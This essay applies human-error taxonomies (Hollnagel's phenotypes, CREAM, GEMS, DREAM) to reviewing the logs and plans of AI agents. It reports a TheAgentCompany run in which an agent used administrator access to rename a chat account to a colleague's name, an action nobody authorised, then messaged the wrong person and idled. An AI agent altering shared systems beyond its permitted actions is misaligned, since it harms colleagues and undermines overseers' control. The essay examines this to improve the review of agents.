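# Observable forms and underlying causes of erroneous action in the review of AI agents

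## Erroneous actions, plans and AI agents

Human reliability research studies how operators of power plants, aircraft and other complex systems come to make errors, and how investigators should describe those errors. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist who specialises in industrial safety, proposed describing the form of an erroneous action (such as acting too early, for too long, on the wrong object or out of order) separately from its cause. He called the form the phenotype and the cause the genotype. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen coined both words in 1909, using "genotype" for an organism's hereditary makeup and "phenotype" for its observable, measurable traits. A biologist cannot simply infer one from the other, because plants that look alike can differ in their genes and plants with the same genes can look different.

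AI agents, which are AI models that work on a task over many steps by calling software tools and reading the results, also make errors, and someone has to review their plans and their actions. One published run shows that identifying the form of a failure takes different evidence from identifying its cause.

### A question for Alex Turner

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on office work in a simulated software company. The company has a code host, a file store, a task tracker and a chat service, and its staff are language models that each play a role from a written profile. One of them plays Alex Turner, a 30-year-old software engineer on the low-code platform team. In one task, the agent has to ask Alex over chat where a certain code repository is, then clone the repository to its own machine and start a server.

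*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a released run of this task. The agent, which has an administrator's login to the chat, opens the user administration page and changes the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". It then addresses its question to Alex but sends it to a different colleague. After that it only waits, and in each of its last 81 turns it reports that no answer has come yet. The run ends after 22 minutes. The agent has cloned nothing, and its account still has Alex's name.

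The log contains 201 events, 98 of them agent actions. If each turn is one action, everything except the waiting happened in roughly the first 17 actions. Only two actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed the systems the agent shared with others. Wang and colleagues add that two of the agent's observations contained evidence of the problem, and that nothing in the run detected or responded to it.

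They use the run as an illustration and leave it out of the 95 failures they later annotated. The models that Xu and colleagues tested came out in 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a lot since, so the run is poor evidence of how often agents fail now. It is a good example because it is public and little happens in it.

Anyone with the log and the task description can work out in a few minutes what the agent did wrong. It changed an account that nobody had asked it to change, asked the wrong person its question, and never cloned the repository. Two readers with opposite opinions about how language models work should list much the same errors.

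It is much harder to determine why the agent did so. Perhaps a search for Alex returned nothing and the model generated a substitute for finding him. The model may instead have misread the administration page as the place to pick a recipient. Or perhaps the login mattered most, since an agent with an ordinary account would presumably never have reached that page. The log provides evidence about each explanation but doesn't establish which is true. To find out, an investigator would have to intervene by giving the agent an ordinary login, making sure that a search for Alex returns him, swapping the model, and repeating the task often enough to see a difference. Any explanation the model wrote for its choice is also some evidence, but it is another output of the same model.

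Xu and colleagues had already described what looks like the same run, but in their version the agent cannot find the right person in the chat and so renames another user to the name it was looking for. In Wang and colleagues' version, the agent renames its own account, and they trace the error to its decision to rename an account rather than search the directory. If these are one run, the log can show whose account was renamed and whether the agent searched first. But Xu and colleagues also file the episode under the heading "Deceiving oneself", which implies something about what the model took to be true at the time, and no single entry among the 201 could confirm that.

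### Three senses of "human error"

Accident investigators have had this argument for decades, mostly over the phrase "human error". *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) opens with a parable about it. A man must enter one number when a machine's screen flashes A and another when it flashes B. One day he enters the A number at the B cue, and the machine blows up instead of shutting down. Many people conclude that operator error caused the accident and that there is nothing more to learn. Some think he should have checked himself, been better trained, or never been given the job. A more enlightened group then blames the managers and designers, who protest that they never touched the keys, that they followed the rules of their profession, and that they had deadlines. By the end, the groups no longer understand one another.

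The people in the parable took a long time to work out what had happened, so the facts of an action are not always easy to establish. Once they had the facts, nobody disputed that the man had entered the A number at the B cue, but they disagreed about why he had done it and whom to blame.

Some of the confusion sits in the phrase itself. Hollnagel and Amalberti (2001), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, went through its semantic, philosophical, logical and practical problems and recommended giving it up. "Human error" has three senses, and speakers slide between them without noticing:

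- It can name a **cause**, as in "the plant blew up because of human error".
- It can name an **event**, the act itself. The man typed the wrong number, and that keystroke was the error.
- It can name a **consequence**. An accountant who finds an error in the books means the wrong total that sits there, whoever or whatever put it there.

The crowd in the parable starts from a consequence (a wrecked machine), works back to an event (the keystroke) and calls that event the cause. The keystroke does explain why the machine blew up, but it doesn't explain why the key was pressed. Someone who uses the same term for the keystroke and its cause will think the inquiry is over before looking for that cause.

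"Agent error" is no better as an explanation. "The server never started because of an agent error" means only that the agent did something wrong and the server did not start, though it sounds like a finding. Adding that the agent "made a bad decision" is still circular, because the bad decision is what needs explaining.

An action is erroneous when it departs from what the plan or the situation required, whether the cause was fatigue, a badly laid-out screen, a false instruction or something nobody will ever identify. This fits the view of Woods and colleagues that an erroneous action is a symptom and that an investigation should start from it. Engineers of dependable computer systems make a similar distinction, which Wang and colleagues adopt: a *fault* is a candidate cause, an *error* is a deviation in the state of the system, and a *failure* is a violation of what the system was supposed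 to deliver. In that vocabulary, "error" describes the state, not the act. For example, renaming an account incorrectly is an erroneous action, and the resulting wrong name is an error.

The term "erroneous action" is more neutral than "human error", but it still involves judgement, because someone has to supply the requirement that the action failed to meet. Woods and colleagues regard attributing error to a person, team or organisation as a social and psychological process, not a technical measurement. Hollnagel and Amalberti would go further and talk about the variability of human performance and how to control it. That may well be the better frame for a theory of accidents, but a reviewer reading an agent's log still needs a term for actions such as sending a message to the wrong person.

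The phrase "human error" survives partly because it is convenient. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* suggests that its simplicity may be both a blessing and a curse. Everyone knows the words, and they may have helped ergonomists persuade outsiders that their field matters, but they may also have unintended effects on safety and justice.

### Agents, tool calls and reference plans

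An agent works in a loop. At each step in OpenHands, the main system that Xu and colleagues tested, the language model receives the history of the run and the latest observation, and generates a response that contains the next action. Usually the action is a **tool call**, a request for a program to do something, written in a format the software can parse. OpenHands offers a command line, a Python session, and a web browser in which the model can navigate, click, type and scroll. The result comes back as the observation for the next step, for instance the output of a command, or a snapshot of a web page with a text outline of its elements.

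The model only generates the requests. The **harness**, the software around the model, builds its input, runs its tool calls and ends the run. Wang and colleagues use "agent" for the model and harness together, while many other writers use it for the model alone. The distinction matters to a reviewer because the log records the joint behaviour of the two, so a defect in the harness can look like a choice by the model.

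The record of a run is its **trajectory**: the sequence of messages, actions and observations. Wang and colleagues write it as

$$\tau = (x_0, a_0, o_1, x_1, a_1, o_2, \ldots, x_T)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $o_{t+1}$ is the result the agent observes, and $x_t$ is the state of the agent and its environment before it acts. A log contains the actions and observations, but the state is only partly observable, so a reader has to infer much of it.

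Judging a trajectory requires a standard, and Wang and colleagues use a task specification $S = (G, I, \mathcal{A}, B)$, where $G$ is the required outcome, $I$ the conditions that must hold throughout, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of authorised actions and $B$ the budget. For the Alex Turner task, $G$ is a cloned repository and a running server, and $\mathcal{A}$ does not include changes to the user directory. The renaming is therefore erroneous whatever the reason for it, and would be even if the agent had gone on to get its answer and start the server.

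A reviewer needs a **reference plan**, the sequence of actions against which to judge a deviation, because a specification does not give the order of the steps. In this example, the plan might be to find Alex's account, send him the question, read the reply, clone the repository and start the server. Without such a sequence, terms like "too early", "skipped" and "out of order" have no meaning.

The two standards can give different results. If the agent had found the repository by browsing the code host and never asked Alex, it would have met $G$ with no forbidden action but left out two steps of the plan. That would be an erroneous action if asking Alex was a requirement, but not if it was only a means of finding the repository. Xu and colleagues settle such questions for their own tasks when they write the scoring. In a task about a tax form, five points depend on the answers in the form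 and three more on whether the agent contacted the finance director about two ambiguous questions.

Often nobody writes the reference plan down. Xu and colleagues report another run in which the agent asks Alex, a simulated colleague, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex names Chen Xinyi, and the agent treats the task as finished without contacting her. They call this a failure because a human would have gone on to talk to Chen Xinyi. They are surely right, but that step comes from their own sense of what the conversation required. They do not discuss the fact that Alex places Chen Xinyi on the frontend team, while the staff list has her as human resources manager. Nothing suggests that this mismatch confused the agent, but anyone trying to explain why it stopped would have to consider Alex as well as the agent.

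A score cannot replace either standard. Xu and colleagues calculate partial credit as half the share of points earned, plus another 0.5 if the agent completes everything. In one of their examples, the agent moves unfinished work items to the next cycle, notifies the people responsible and clones a repository, but fails to run the code coverage script and never produces the report. It earns 4 of 8 points and a score of 0.25. That score measures a consequence, so an agent that did the same steps in the wrong order, or did them all and then deleted half the results, could get the same score.

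### Before the run and after it

People can review an agent's plan before the agent carries it out, and approve, amend or refuse it, or they can review the trajectory afterwards, usually because something went wrong. Wang and colleagues treat these as separate phases of operation. The first covers setting the goal, permissions and budget, and the second covers reviewing traces and incidents, assigning ownership and updating policy. Some systems also ask a person to approve individual tool calls during a run, which belongs with the review of plans because the reviewer acts before the call takes effect.

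A reviewer of a plan can judge only the actions the agent intends to take, because there are no observations or outcome yet. The reviewer may be able to spot a missing step or a wrong recipient, but not 81 reports of waiting. If the agent in the chat had submitted a plan at the start, the plan would probably have resembled the reference plan above, and a careful reviewer would have approved it. The renaming was a departure that came up along the way, so the time to stop it was at the tool call that changed the account.

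The reviewer of a log can see the agent's actions, its observations and how the run ended. Knowing the ending is useful, but it also changes how people judge the steps that led there, a bias that Woods and colleagues list among their basic premises. A reader who knows that the agent waited in vain for 81 turns finds the renaming absurd from the start. The reviewer also comes too late to prevent anything. Wang and colleagues point out that in this run, even restoring the agent's own state to an earlier point would leave the account under Alex Turner's name, and somebody would have to change it back in the user directory.

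## The observable forms of erroneous action

Two readers who list what the agent did wrong in the Alex Turner run may word or divide their lists differently. Hollnagel wanted a fixed vocabulary for such lists. In *The phenotype of erroneous actions* (1993), he argued that existing taxonomies of human error worked badly in practice, mainly because they did not clearly separate how an erroneous action appears from what caused it. He attributed this confusion to their reliance on subjective evidence. When a technician says "I forgot to reopen the valve", the statement contains an observation (the valve stayed closed) and an explanation (the technician's memory failed). A taxonomy that draws on such statements will include both observations and explanations.

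The Generic Error-Modelling System (GEMS), which the psychologist James Reason published in 1990, sorts errors by their cognitive cause, but its list of slips mixes causes with observable forms. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) summarises these slips. "Perceptual confusion" is a cause, "reversal" is a form, and "omission following an interruption" combines a form with a cause. This mixture suited Reason's purpose, which was to explain errors. But an observer who sees a technician turn the wrong valve can't record a perceptual confusion without first deciding that the two valves looked alike to the technician.

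Hollnagel's remedy was to list the forms by themselves and put the causes somewhere else.

### Nine forms visible in a single action

Hollnagel called the simplest forms zero-order phenotypes. An observer can detect each of them by comparing the performance of a single action with the plan. Bolton's restatement defines nine:

| Zero-order phenotype | What the observer sees |
|---|---|
| Premature start | An action begins too early |
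| Delayed start | An action begins too late |
| Premature finish | An action ends too early |
| Delayed completion | An action ends too late |
| Omission | A planned action does not happen |
| Jump forward | An action happens that belongs later in the plan |
| Jump backward | An action happens that the person has already performed |
| Repetition | The last action happens again |
| Intrusion | An action happens that is not in the plan |

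The list follows almost mechanically from the idea of a plan, whatever the kind of work. Suppose the plan is an ordered list of actions, and an observer waits for the next one. If a different action occurs, it may be the one that just happened (repetition), one from earlier in the plan (jump backward), one from later in the plan (jump forward), or one that isn't in the plan at all (intrusion). If the expected action never occurs, that is an omission. Any action can also start or end too early or too late, which gives the other four forms.

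Only those last four forms require a measure of time. *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) describes software that inserts deviations into task models. The software leaves out the four timing forms because the models do not represent time explicitly, but it can still reproduce the other five.

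The derivation assumes that the plan always fixes a single next action, but many plans don't. The task notation Bolton uses has nine operators for relating the parts of a task. Some require every part to happen but in any order, and some let the parts overlap. If a plan allows two steps in either order, swapping them is not an erroneous action. An observer therefore needs to know which parts of the order matter.

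### Forms that take several actions to see

Other forms appear only as a pattern across several actions. Hollnagel called these first-order phenotypes and defined them as combinations of zero-order ones. Bolton lists eight:

| First-order phenotype | What the observer sees |
|---|---|
| Spurious intrusion | Several unplanned actions in a row |
| Jump or skip | Several steps passed over, forwards or backwards |
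| Place losing | Planned steps in an arbitrary order, through repeated skips and jumps |
| Recovery | A return to steps left out earlier, through several jumps |
| Side tracking | One part of a plan in place of another |
| Capture | Part of some other sequence of actions in the wrong place, through several intrusions |
| Reversal | Two neighbouring steps in the wrong order, through a skip and a jump backward |
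| Time compression | Several premature starts, premature finishes or both |

Hollnagel also discussed second-order phenotypes, which would be patterns of first-order ones, but Bolton notes that he did not spell out any.

### Six steps and five sequences

Suppose a technician has to replace a rupture disk, a thin plate that bursts to relieve the pressure in a vessel when it gets too high. The plan has six steps:

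- A: close the isolation valve
- B: take out the burst disk
- C: fit the new disk
- D: reopen the isolation valve
- E: sign the work order
- F: tell the control room that the job is done

An observer can score the technician's actions with a simple convention. The observer keeps a finger on the plan and moves it to each planned action as the technician performs it. The next expected action is the first one after the finger that the technician has not yet done.

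In the sequence **A B C D E E F**, the actions match the plan up to the first E. The observer then expects F but sees E again, which is a repetition because E was the last action. F follows as planned. The technician has signed the work order twice, and a single zero-order phenotype describes the error.

**A B C E D F.** The technician signs the work order before reopening the valve.

| Observed | Expected | Record |
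|---|---|---|
| A | A | match |
| B | B | match |
| C | C | match |
| E | D | jump forward, skipping D |
| D | F | jump backward |
| F | F | match |

A reversal of two neighbouring steps is a skip followed by a jump backward. Bolton defines a jump backward as performing an action that the person has already performed, but the technician had not yet performed D. The definition of reversal therefore works only if "backward" means to an earlier step in the plan, whether or not the person has already performed it. Recovery needs the same broader meaning, because a person who goes back to an omitted step is performing it for the first time.

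In the sequence **A B C X Y D E F**, X and Y are unplanned actions in which the technician drains a nearby pipe and then flushes it. Each is an intrusion, and together they make a spurious intrusion. If draining and flushing are consecutive steps in the weekly cleaning routine, the sequence also fits Bolton's definition of capture.

*How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, 2020) reproduces a taxonomy by Fields in which *sidetracking* means carrying out an unrelated segment and then resuming the correct sequence, as the technician did. In the same taxonomy, *capture* means carrying out an unrelated sequence instead of the expected one. Bolton's *side tracking* replaces one part of a plan with another, and the earlier list by Bolton and colleagues does not include it. The three vocabularies name the pattern differently, but all are compatible with the record that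 two unplanned actions occurred between C and D.

**A B C F D E.** The technician calls the control room straight after fitting the disk, then reopens the valve and signs. By the convention above, F is a jump forward over two steps, D is a jump backward, and E is what the observer expects next. The observer could equally say that the call came too early, or that the valve and the signature came too late. A schedule could settle which description is right, but the order of events shows only that the actions changed places. If the call was due at three o'clock and came then, the other two steps were late.

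In the sequence **A B C E F**, the technician never reopens the valve (step D). The observer records a jump forward when E occurs instead of D, and can also record an omission when the job ends without D. Both descriptions fit the five actions equally well. In Bolton and colleagues' software, the same component produces both skips and omissions.

"Jump forward" places the deviation at E, which is in the record, while "omission" places it at D, which is not. Someone who searches the record only for wrong entries will find a signature on a work order and may see nothing odd about it. To notice the closed valve, they have to check the plan for steps missing from the record.

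### Precision and meaningfulness

Two of these sequences, the reversal and the one without D, begin with the same four actions, A B C E. At that point the observer knows that E came where D should have been, but can't tell whether the technician has swapped two steps, which may do no harm, or will skip D and leave the vessel without its relief line.

Hollnagel ended the 1993 paper with this problem, which he described as a trade-off between precision and meaningfulness. Zero-order phenotypes are precise because one action and a plan are enough to establish them, but they mean little by themselves. A reader learns much more about the run from a first-order phenotype such as reversal or place losing, but the observer has to wait for more actions and then decide which pattern they make. In the X Y sequence, that decision depended on whether the observer knew the weekly cleaning routine.

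The trade-off had practical consequences for Hollnagel, because the paper also describes RESQ, a system for monitoring operators' actions. A monitor that reports every zero-order deviation raises the alarm as soon as E appears, including on all the days when D follows ten seconds later. A monitor that waits for the pattern can give a more useful warning, but the warning may come after somebody has put the vessel back under pressure. Someone reading a finished record can look for patterns from the start, because the delay doesn't matter, though the ambiguities between patterns remain.

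### CREAM's eight error modes

In 1998 Hollnagel published a longer list of forms as part of his Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM). Analysts can use CREAM to investigate an accident or to predict what might go wrong in a task. Hollnagel now called the forms "error modes" and kept them in a separate group from the causes. The practitioners' summary *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)* gives eight modes in four groups:

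| Group | Error mode | Sub-types |
|---|---|---|
| Action at the wrong time | Timing | too early, too late, omission |
| | Duration | too long, too short |
| Action of the wrong type | Force | too much, too little |
| | Distance | too short, too far |
| | Speed | too fast, too slow |
| | Direction | wrong direction |
| Action at the wrong object | Object | wrong action, wrong object |
| Action in the wrong place | Sequence | reversal, repetition, commission, intrusion |

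The term "wrong place" is misleading because it refers to a position in the sequence of actions, not to a location. Askarpour adds the same caution to Fields's taxonomy. Someone who presses the right button on the wrong control panel has therefore acted on the wrong object.

The largest change from 1993 is that five modes now describe properties of a single action: object, force, distance, speed and direction. When a plan is written as a series of letters, a step such as D can only be present or absent. If the technician turns the isolation valve the wrong way at step D, then under the 1993 list the turn can only be classed as an unplanned action and D as missing. In CREAM it is a "wrong direction" error.

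Omission was also a form of its own in 1993, a gap in the list of steps, but in CREAM it is a sub-type of timing, next to "too late". This makes some sense because an observer who is waiting for a step can't tell whether it is late or missing until the job is over, so an omission can be seen as a delay that never ends. The drawback is that the sequence A B C E F now counts as an action at the wrong time if the observer describes it as an omission, but as an action in the wrong place if the observer describes it as a jump over D.

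Reversal, by contrast, changed from a combination of two zero-order phenotypes in Hollnagel's earlier definition to a basic sub-type of sequence in CREAM. An analyst who uses CREAM can therefore record a reversal directly.

The treatment of time differs more subtly. Suppose the plan is to start an action at time $s$ and finish it at time $f$, and that the person actually starts at $s'$ and finishes at $f'$. Taken literally, the 1993 forms compare the two starting times and the two finishing times:

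$$s' - s \quad \text{and} \quad f' - f$$

CREAM's modes compare the starting times and the durations:

$$s' - s \quad \text{and} \quad (f' - s') - (f - s)$$

If the technician should work on the disk from 10:00 to 10:10 but works from 10:05 to 10:15, this is a delayed start and a delayed completion on the 1993 list. In CREAM, the action is too late but has the right duration. If the technician works from 10:05 to 10:10 instead, this is only a delayed start on the 1993 list, while in CREAM the action is both too late and too short. CREAM's description is more useful to anyone who suspects that the technician rushed. An analyst can compute either description if the record includes the actual times, but can't always convert one to the other from the labels alone.

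According to the practitioners' summary, validation data on how well the list works in use are limited, though Hollnagel and two colleagues reported in 1998 that 68.6% of the errors they predicted with CREAM's taxonomy matched actual errors and outcomes. Their study tested prediction, so it doesn't show whether two people watching the same event would choose the same error mode.

In 2012, Hollnagel added a disclaimer to *CREAM*, his web introduction to the method, saying that he considers the method obsolete. He objects that it looks at how actions fail instead of how performance varies, and that it indirectly supports the concept of "error". Both objections are in line with the position he took with Amalberti. He also objects that the method singles out the human as one component of the system. An observer can still use the list of forms without the rest of the method, but one who accepts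 Hollnagel's point about variability would also want to record the late and out-of-order actions that turned out well.

### Time, space and energy

The 1993 list rests on the logic of a plan. Ljung Aust, Habibovic and colleagues (2012) instead use physics to justify the categories in the Driving Reliability and Error Analysis Method (DREAM), which adapts CREAM to road accidents. In *Manual for DREAM Version 3.2*, they argue that because all accidents happen in time and space and involve mass in motion, a fairly small set of categories based on time, space and energy can classify the behaviour that precedes them. They also hope that physical terms will help investigators resist arguing about whose fault the accident was.

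Their list has six phenotypes:

- timing: too early, too late, or no action
- speed: too high or too low
- distance: too short
- direction: wrong direction
- force: surplus or insufficient
- object: adjacent object

Omission is again classed under timing, as "no action". Ljung Aust and colleagues don't explain in their overview of the phenotypes why duration and sequence are no longer included, but leaving them out makes sense for driving, which has no list of lettered steps. They describe driving as continuous adaptation to a changing environment, in which drivers have to stay within the situation's safety margins.

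The physical approach has its own problem, because time, distance and speed depend on one another. Ljung Aust and colleagues concede that when a car hits an oncoming car while overtaking, the phenotype could logically be timing (the driver pulled out too early or too late), distance (the stretch of free road was too short) or speed (the car was too slow to get past).

A little algebra shows why. Suppose the overtaking car travels at speed $v$, the slower car at $w$ and the oncoming car at $u$, and that the overtaking car has to gain a length $g$ on the slower one before it can pull back in. This takes a time $g/(v-w)$. Meanwhile the overtaking car and the oncoming car approach each other at a combined speed of $v+u$. If $L$ is the distance between those two at the start, the manoeuvre is safe only if

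$$L \ge (v+u)\,\frac{g}{v-w}$$

When a collision happens, this condition has failed. Different investigators can describe the same shortfall by saying that $L$ was too small, that $v$ was too low (the right-hand side shrinks as $v$ grows), or that the driver should have waited for a larger $L$.

Ljung Aust and colleagues resolve the matter by adding detail. They suppose that the driver was going uphill at 160 km/h, close to a crest, on a road with a limit of 110. "Too low speed" is then a poor description and "too short distance" is a better one, but they settle on "too early action" because driver training teaches people not to overtake without a clear view of enough road. The physical details narrowed the choice, and they used this driving rule to make the final decision.

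To make investigators' choices more consistent, they specify that the phenotype must capture the first observable effect of the driver's failure to adapt, after the normal driving situation has broken down. This effect occurs when a driver running a red light passes the light, or when a driver changing lanes leaves the original lane. They also recommend phenotypes for common types of accident.

Even so, the advice is not always consistent. When an oncoming car enters a driver's lane while overtaking, the manual recommends a late action, no action or too high a speed as the driver's phenotype. A later passage on an oncoming vehicle that crosses into the driver's lane suggests "too short distance" for the same moment. This inconsistency does limited harm within DREAM, because every phenotype links to the same set of possible causes and an investigator who chooses a less suitable one can still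 reach the right explanation. It would do more harm in a study that counted the phenotypes.

### The forms in 200 major accidents

Such counts exist for CREAM. Engineers have gone through the reports on 200 major industrial accidents and coded them with its categories. Nearly two thirds of the accidents happened at refineries, chemical and petrochemical plants, and oil and gas production sites. An erroneous action by someone carrying out the work appeared in 100 of the 200, in these forms:

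| Form | Accidents | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong place (sequence) | 51 | 25.5% |
| Wrong time | 29 | 14.5% |
| Wrong type | 27 | 13.5% |
| Wrong object | 6 | 3.0% |

The four rows add up to 113, so some accidents involved more than one form. The counts are only for the four groups, so they can't show, for example, how often people used too much force rather than too much speed.

Errors of sequence are by far the most common, but the coding may account for part of their lead. One of the 200 accidents involved a job much like the one in the six-step plan above. In June 2008, an operator at a tyre and rubber factory in Houston closed an isolation valve to replace a rupture disk on a heat exchanger that contained ammonia. The operator fitted the new disk, but nobody reopened the valve. The next day another operator closed a second valve, which blocked the remaining route for relieving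 the pressure, and began to clean the pipes with steam. The heat exchanger burst and killed a worker.

The coders recorded the first operator's action as a jump forward, which is an action in the wrong place. Under the practitioners' summary of CREAM, they could equally have recorded it as an omission, which is an action at the wrong time. Omission arguably fits better, because a jump forward needs a later step to jump to, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had signed off the work order. If the coders treated other skipped steps the same way, reclassifying them as omissions would move cases from the first row of the table to the second.

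The sample also contains only investigated disasters, so its small number of wrong-object errors doesn't show that these errors are rare in ordinary work, where people may notice and correct them before they cause harm.

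## The causes behind erroneous actions in human reliability research

Nobody reopened the isolation valve in Houston after the operator fitted the new rupture disk, and this omission could have had several causes. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, James Reason, who devised GEMS, describes four points at which a step can drop out of a job. The person may leave it out of the plan, plan it but then forget the intention, skip it while doing the work, or fail to notice on checking that it is missing. Someone standing beside the valve would see it stay closed in all four cases.

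Whatever produced the omission is its genotype. Ljung Aust and colleagues hold that investigators can never observe a causal mechanism and must always infer it. This applies even to the visible genotypes on DREAM's list, such as an object on the road. An investigator can photograph a hedge that blocks the view at a junction, but calling the hedge a cause means that a driver would have braked if it had been lower, and no photograph can show that. Other genotypes, such as fatigue or a mistaken expectation, are not visible even as conditions, so investigators have to deduce them from interviews and circumstances.

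The comparison with biology is weak here because a laboratory can determine an organism's genotype from a tissue sample, but an accident investigator has no such test for the causes of an action. Ljung Aust and colleagues therefore describe DREAM as a way to organise explanations rather than provide them.

### Layers in an incident report

Researchers were separating the observable forms of error from their causes well before Hollnagel's 1993 paper. Many error schemes start with a "phenomenological" list of omissions, repetitions, substitutions and so on, which describes errors as actions and interactions with equipment. The mechanisms behind errors belong to a deeper level, where an error may originate in the person (endogenous) or in the surroundings (exogenous).

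Rasmussen, Pedersen and colleagues (1981), in *Classification system for reporting events involving human malfunctions*, built several such layers into a reporting scheme for nuclear power plants. Jens Rasmussen worked at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, and his co-authors came from French and European nuclear organisations. Their scheme has 24 categories, half of them about people. These matter most here:

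| Layer | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| External mode | How the task went wrong | Omitted act, wrong component |
| Internal malfunction | The step in the person's decision process that failed | Detection, identification, decision, action |
| Mechanism | How that step failed psychologically | Misreading, forgetting an isolated act |
| Cause | An event that set it off | Distraction, excessive demand, illness |
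| Situation and shaping factors | Conditions that made it likelier | Night shift, noise, conflicting goals |

Suppose a colleague's question interrupted the technician just after the new disk went in, and the technician forgot to reopen the valve. The external mode is an omitted act. The internal malfunction is in the action, because the technician had understood the job and chosen the right task. The cause is distraction by another person. The mechanism is forgetting an isolated act, which Rasmussen and colleagues define as one that the surrounding work doesn't prompt or that has no immediate effect on what the person does next. Reopening the valve fits this definition well, since the disk replacement looks finished whether or not the valve is open.

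Rasmussen and colleagues define "cause" narrowly, as an event or a change in the person's normal working conditions that came before the inappropriate act. Constant noise in a control room makes errors more likely, but it isn't a cause under this definition. They chose the definition because they wanted to estimate error rates, which required causes they could count.

They also assigned the reporting of form and cause to different people. Plant staff would record the external mode on a preprinted form, while human factors specialists would work out the internal malfunction, cause and mechanism, partly through interviews. The specialists would record only the first decision step that failed, because event reports seldom contain enough information to reconstruct the later ones.

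Rasmussen and colleagues warn that people who trace an accident backwards tend to stop at an inappropriate human act, because it is hard to continue the trace "through" a person and everyone accepts that people make mistakes. They therefore ask analysts to take special care to look for external causes, but admit that event reports generally contain no reliable information about these causes.

### Slips and mistakes in GEMS

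GEMS builds on a distinction by Rasmussen between three levels at which people control what they do: practised skill, learned rules, and reasoning from knowledge. Bolton summarises the resulting types of error:

- A *slip* is a skill-based failure. The person knows how to do the task and intends to do it correctly, but a problem with attention spoils the execution.
- A *rule-based mistake* happens when the person applies a rule wrongly or follows an inadequate plan.
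- A *knowledge-based mistake* happens when the person lacks the knowledge to form a proper plan for the situation.

*The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* has medical examples of three kinds of error. A physician writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5, which is a slip. Another physician uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney problems, which is a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who doesn't know that kidney disease calls for a dose adjustment leaves the dose unchanged, which is a knowledge-based mistake. A pharmacist who compares the three prescriptions with the correct doses finds a wrong amount on each. A clearer prescription form might help the first physician but would not help the junior doctor, who needs to learn how kidney disease affects dosing.

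Rule-based mistakes come in several kinds. A person may misapply a good rule, as when a doctor treats a feverish child as another flu case during an epidemic, but the child has meningitis. A person may also follow a bad rule. Before the Clapham rail disaster, a technician rewiring a signal box habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them. Finally, a person may fail to apply a good rule, such as a standard operating procedure.

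GEMS goes into most detail about slips, and names several mechanisms behind them:

- *Double capture*, usually called a capture error, happens when something takes the person's attention and a more familiar routine replaces the intended one.
- *Omission following an interruption* happens when an outside event draws attention away and the person then leaves out a step.
- *Reduced intentionality* means losing track of an intention halfway through. Reason describes people who stare into an open drawer with no idea what they came for.
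- *Perceptual confusion* is the right action on the wrong object, because the two objects look alike.
- *Interference* blends two tasks that are active at once. A man who had just put down the phone walked up to some visitors with his hand out and said "Smith speaking".
- *Mistimed checks* come from too much attention. The person stops to ask how far a routine has got, answers wrongly, and omits or repeats a step, or reverses two.

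Reason estimates that about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips are intrusions of a strong habit, the usual result of a capture error. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge, and six people died. He normally drove that route in a single-decker, and he told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker.

His statement is the direct evidence for what he was thinking, and an investigator might doubt it. But the bus company's rosters could confirm his usual vehicle, which would support the explanation independently of what he said. Reason's general principle is that when attention, memory or knowledge falls short, the mind defaults to a response that is frequent and familiar in that context. An investigator can therefore check whether the person often performed the wrong action in similar surroundings. A match doesn't prove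 capture, but it makes capture considerably more plausible than it would be for an action the person had never done before.

The mechanisms are harder to tell apart than their names suggest. Reason says a mistimed check usually begins when someone asks "where am I?" after an interruption. If the technician answers the colleague's question, wonders how far the job had got, and wrongly concludes that the valve is already open, the omission follows an interruption and also results from a mistimed check. Bolton attributes the fuzzy distinctions to GEMS's informal definitions but still finds the scheme useful.

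### Errors and violations

All of these people were trying to do the job properly, whereas someone who commits a *violation* deliberately departs from a rule or procedure. A technician who leaves the valve closed to save a walk, expecting the next shift to open it, has committed a violation rather than a slip.

Reason classifies errors by intention. If the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse (a failure of memory). If they went as planned but the plan did not achieve its aim, the error is a mistake. The technician who saves the walk makes neither kind of error, because the actions went as planned and saved the walk. The technician instead fails to meet the standard set by the procedure, which somebody else wrote.

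Reason says that failing to comply with a standard procedure can be both an error and a violation. For example, a driver may deliberately break the speed limit and also misjudge the distance to an oncoming car.

Rasmussen and colleagues listed intentional acts and sabotage separately from spontaneous human error in their causes. Cutting corners differs from sabotage because the person usually wants the plant to keep running. DREAM has no separate class for violations, but its genotypes include "habitually stretching rules and recommendations", which it lists among a driver's permanent personal factors. An investigator using DREAM would therefore record habitual violation as one possible cause among many.

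A technician may leave a valve closed because they forgot it, cut a corner or wanted to wreck the heat exchanger. Intention is probably the hardest genotype, or underlying cause, to establish by interview, since a person who broke a rule on purpose has a good reason to say they forgot.

### CREAM's three groups of causes

Most of the causes in GEMS lie inside the person's head. In CREAM, Hollnagel gave the surroundings far more room, and two of his three groups lie outside the person. The practitioners' summary *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)* lists their members:

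| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Person | Specific cognitive functions; temporary personal conditions; permanent personal conditions |
| Technology | Equipment; procedures; temporary interface problems; permanent interface problems |
| Organisation | Communication; organisation; training; ambient conditions; working conditions |

Some placements are a little surprising. A badly written procedure counts as technology, and noise or poor lighting would presumably count as ambient conditions, which fall under organisation. These placements make sense if the grouping is meant to identify who could fix the problem.

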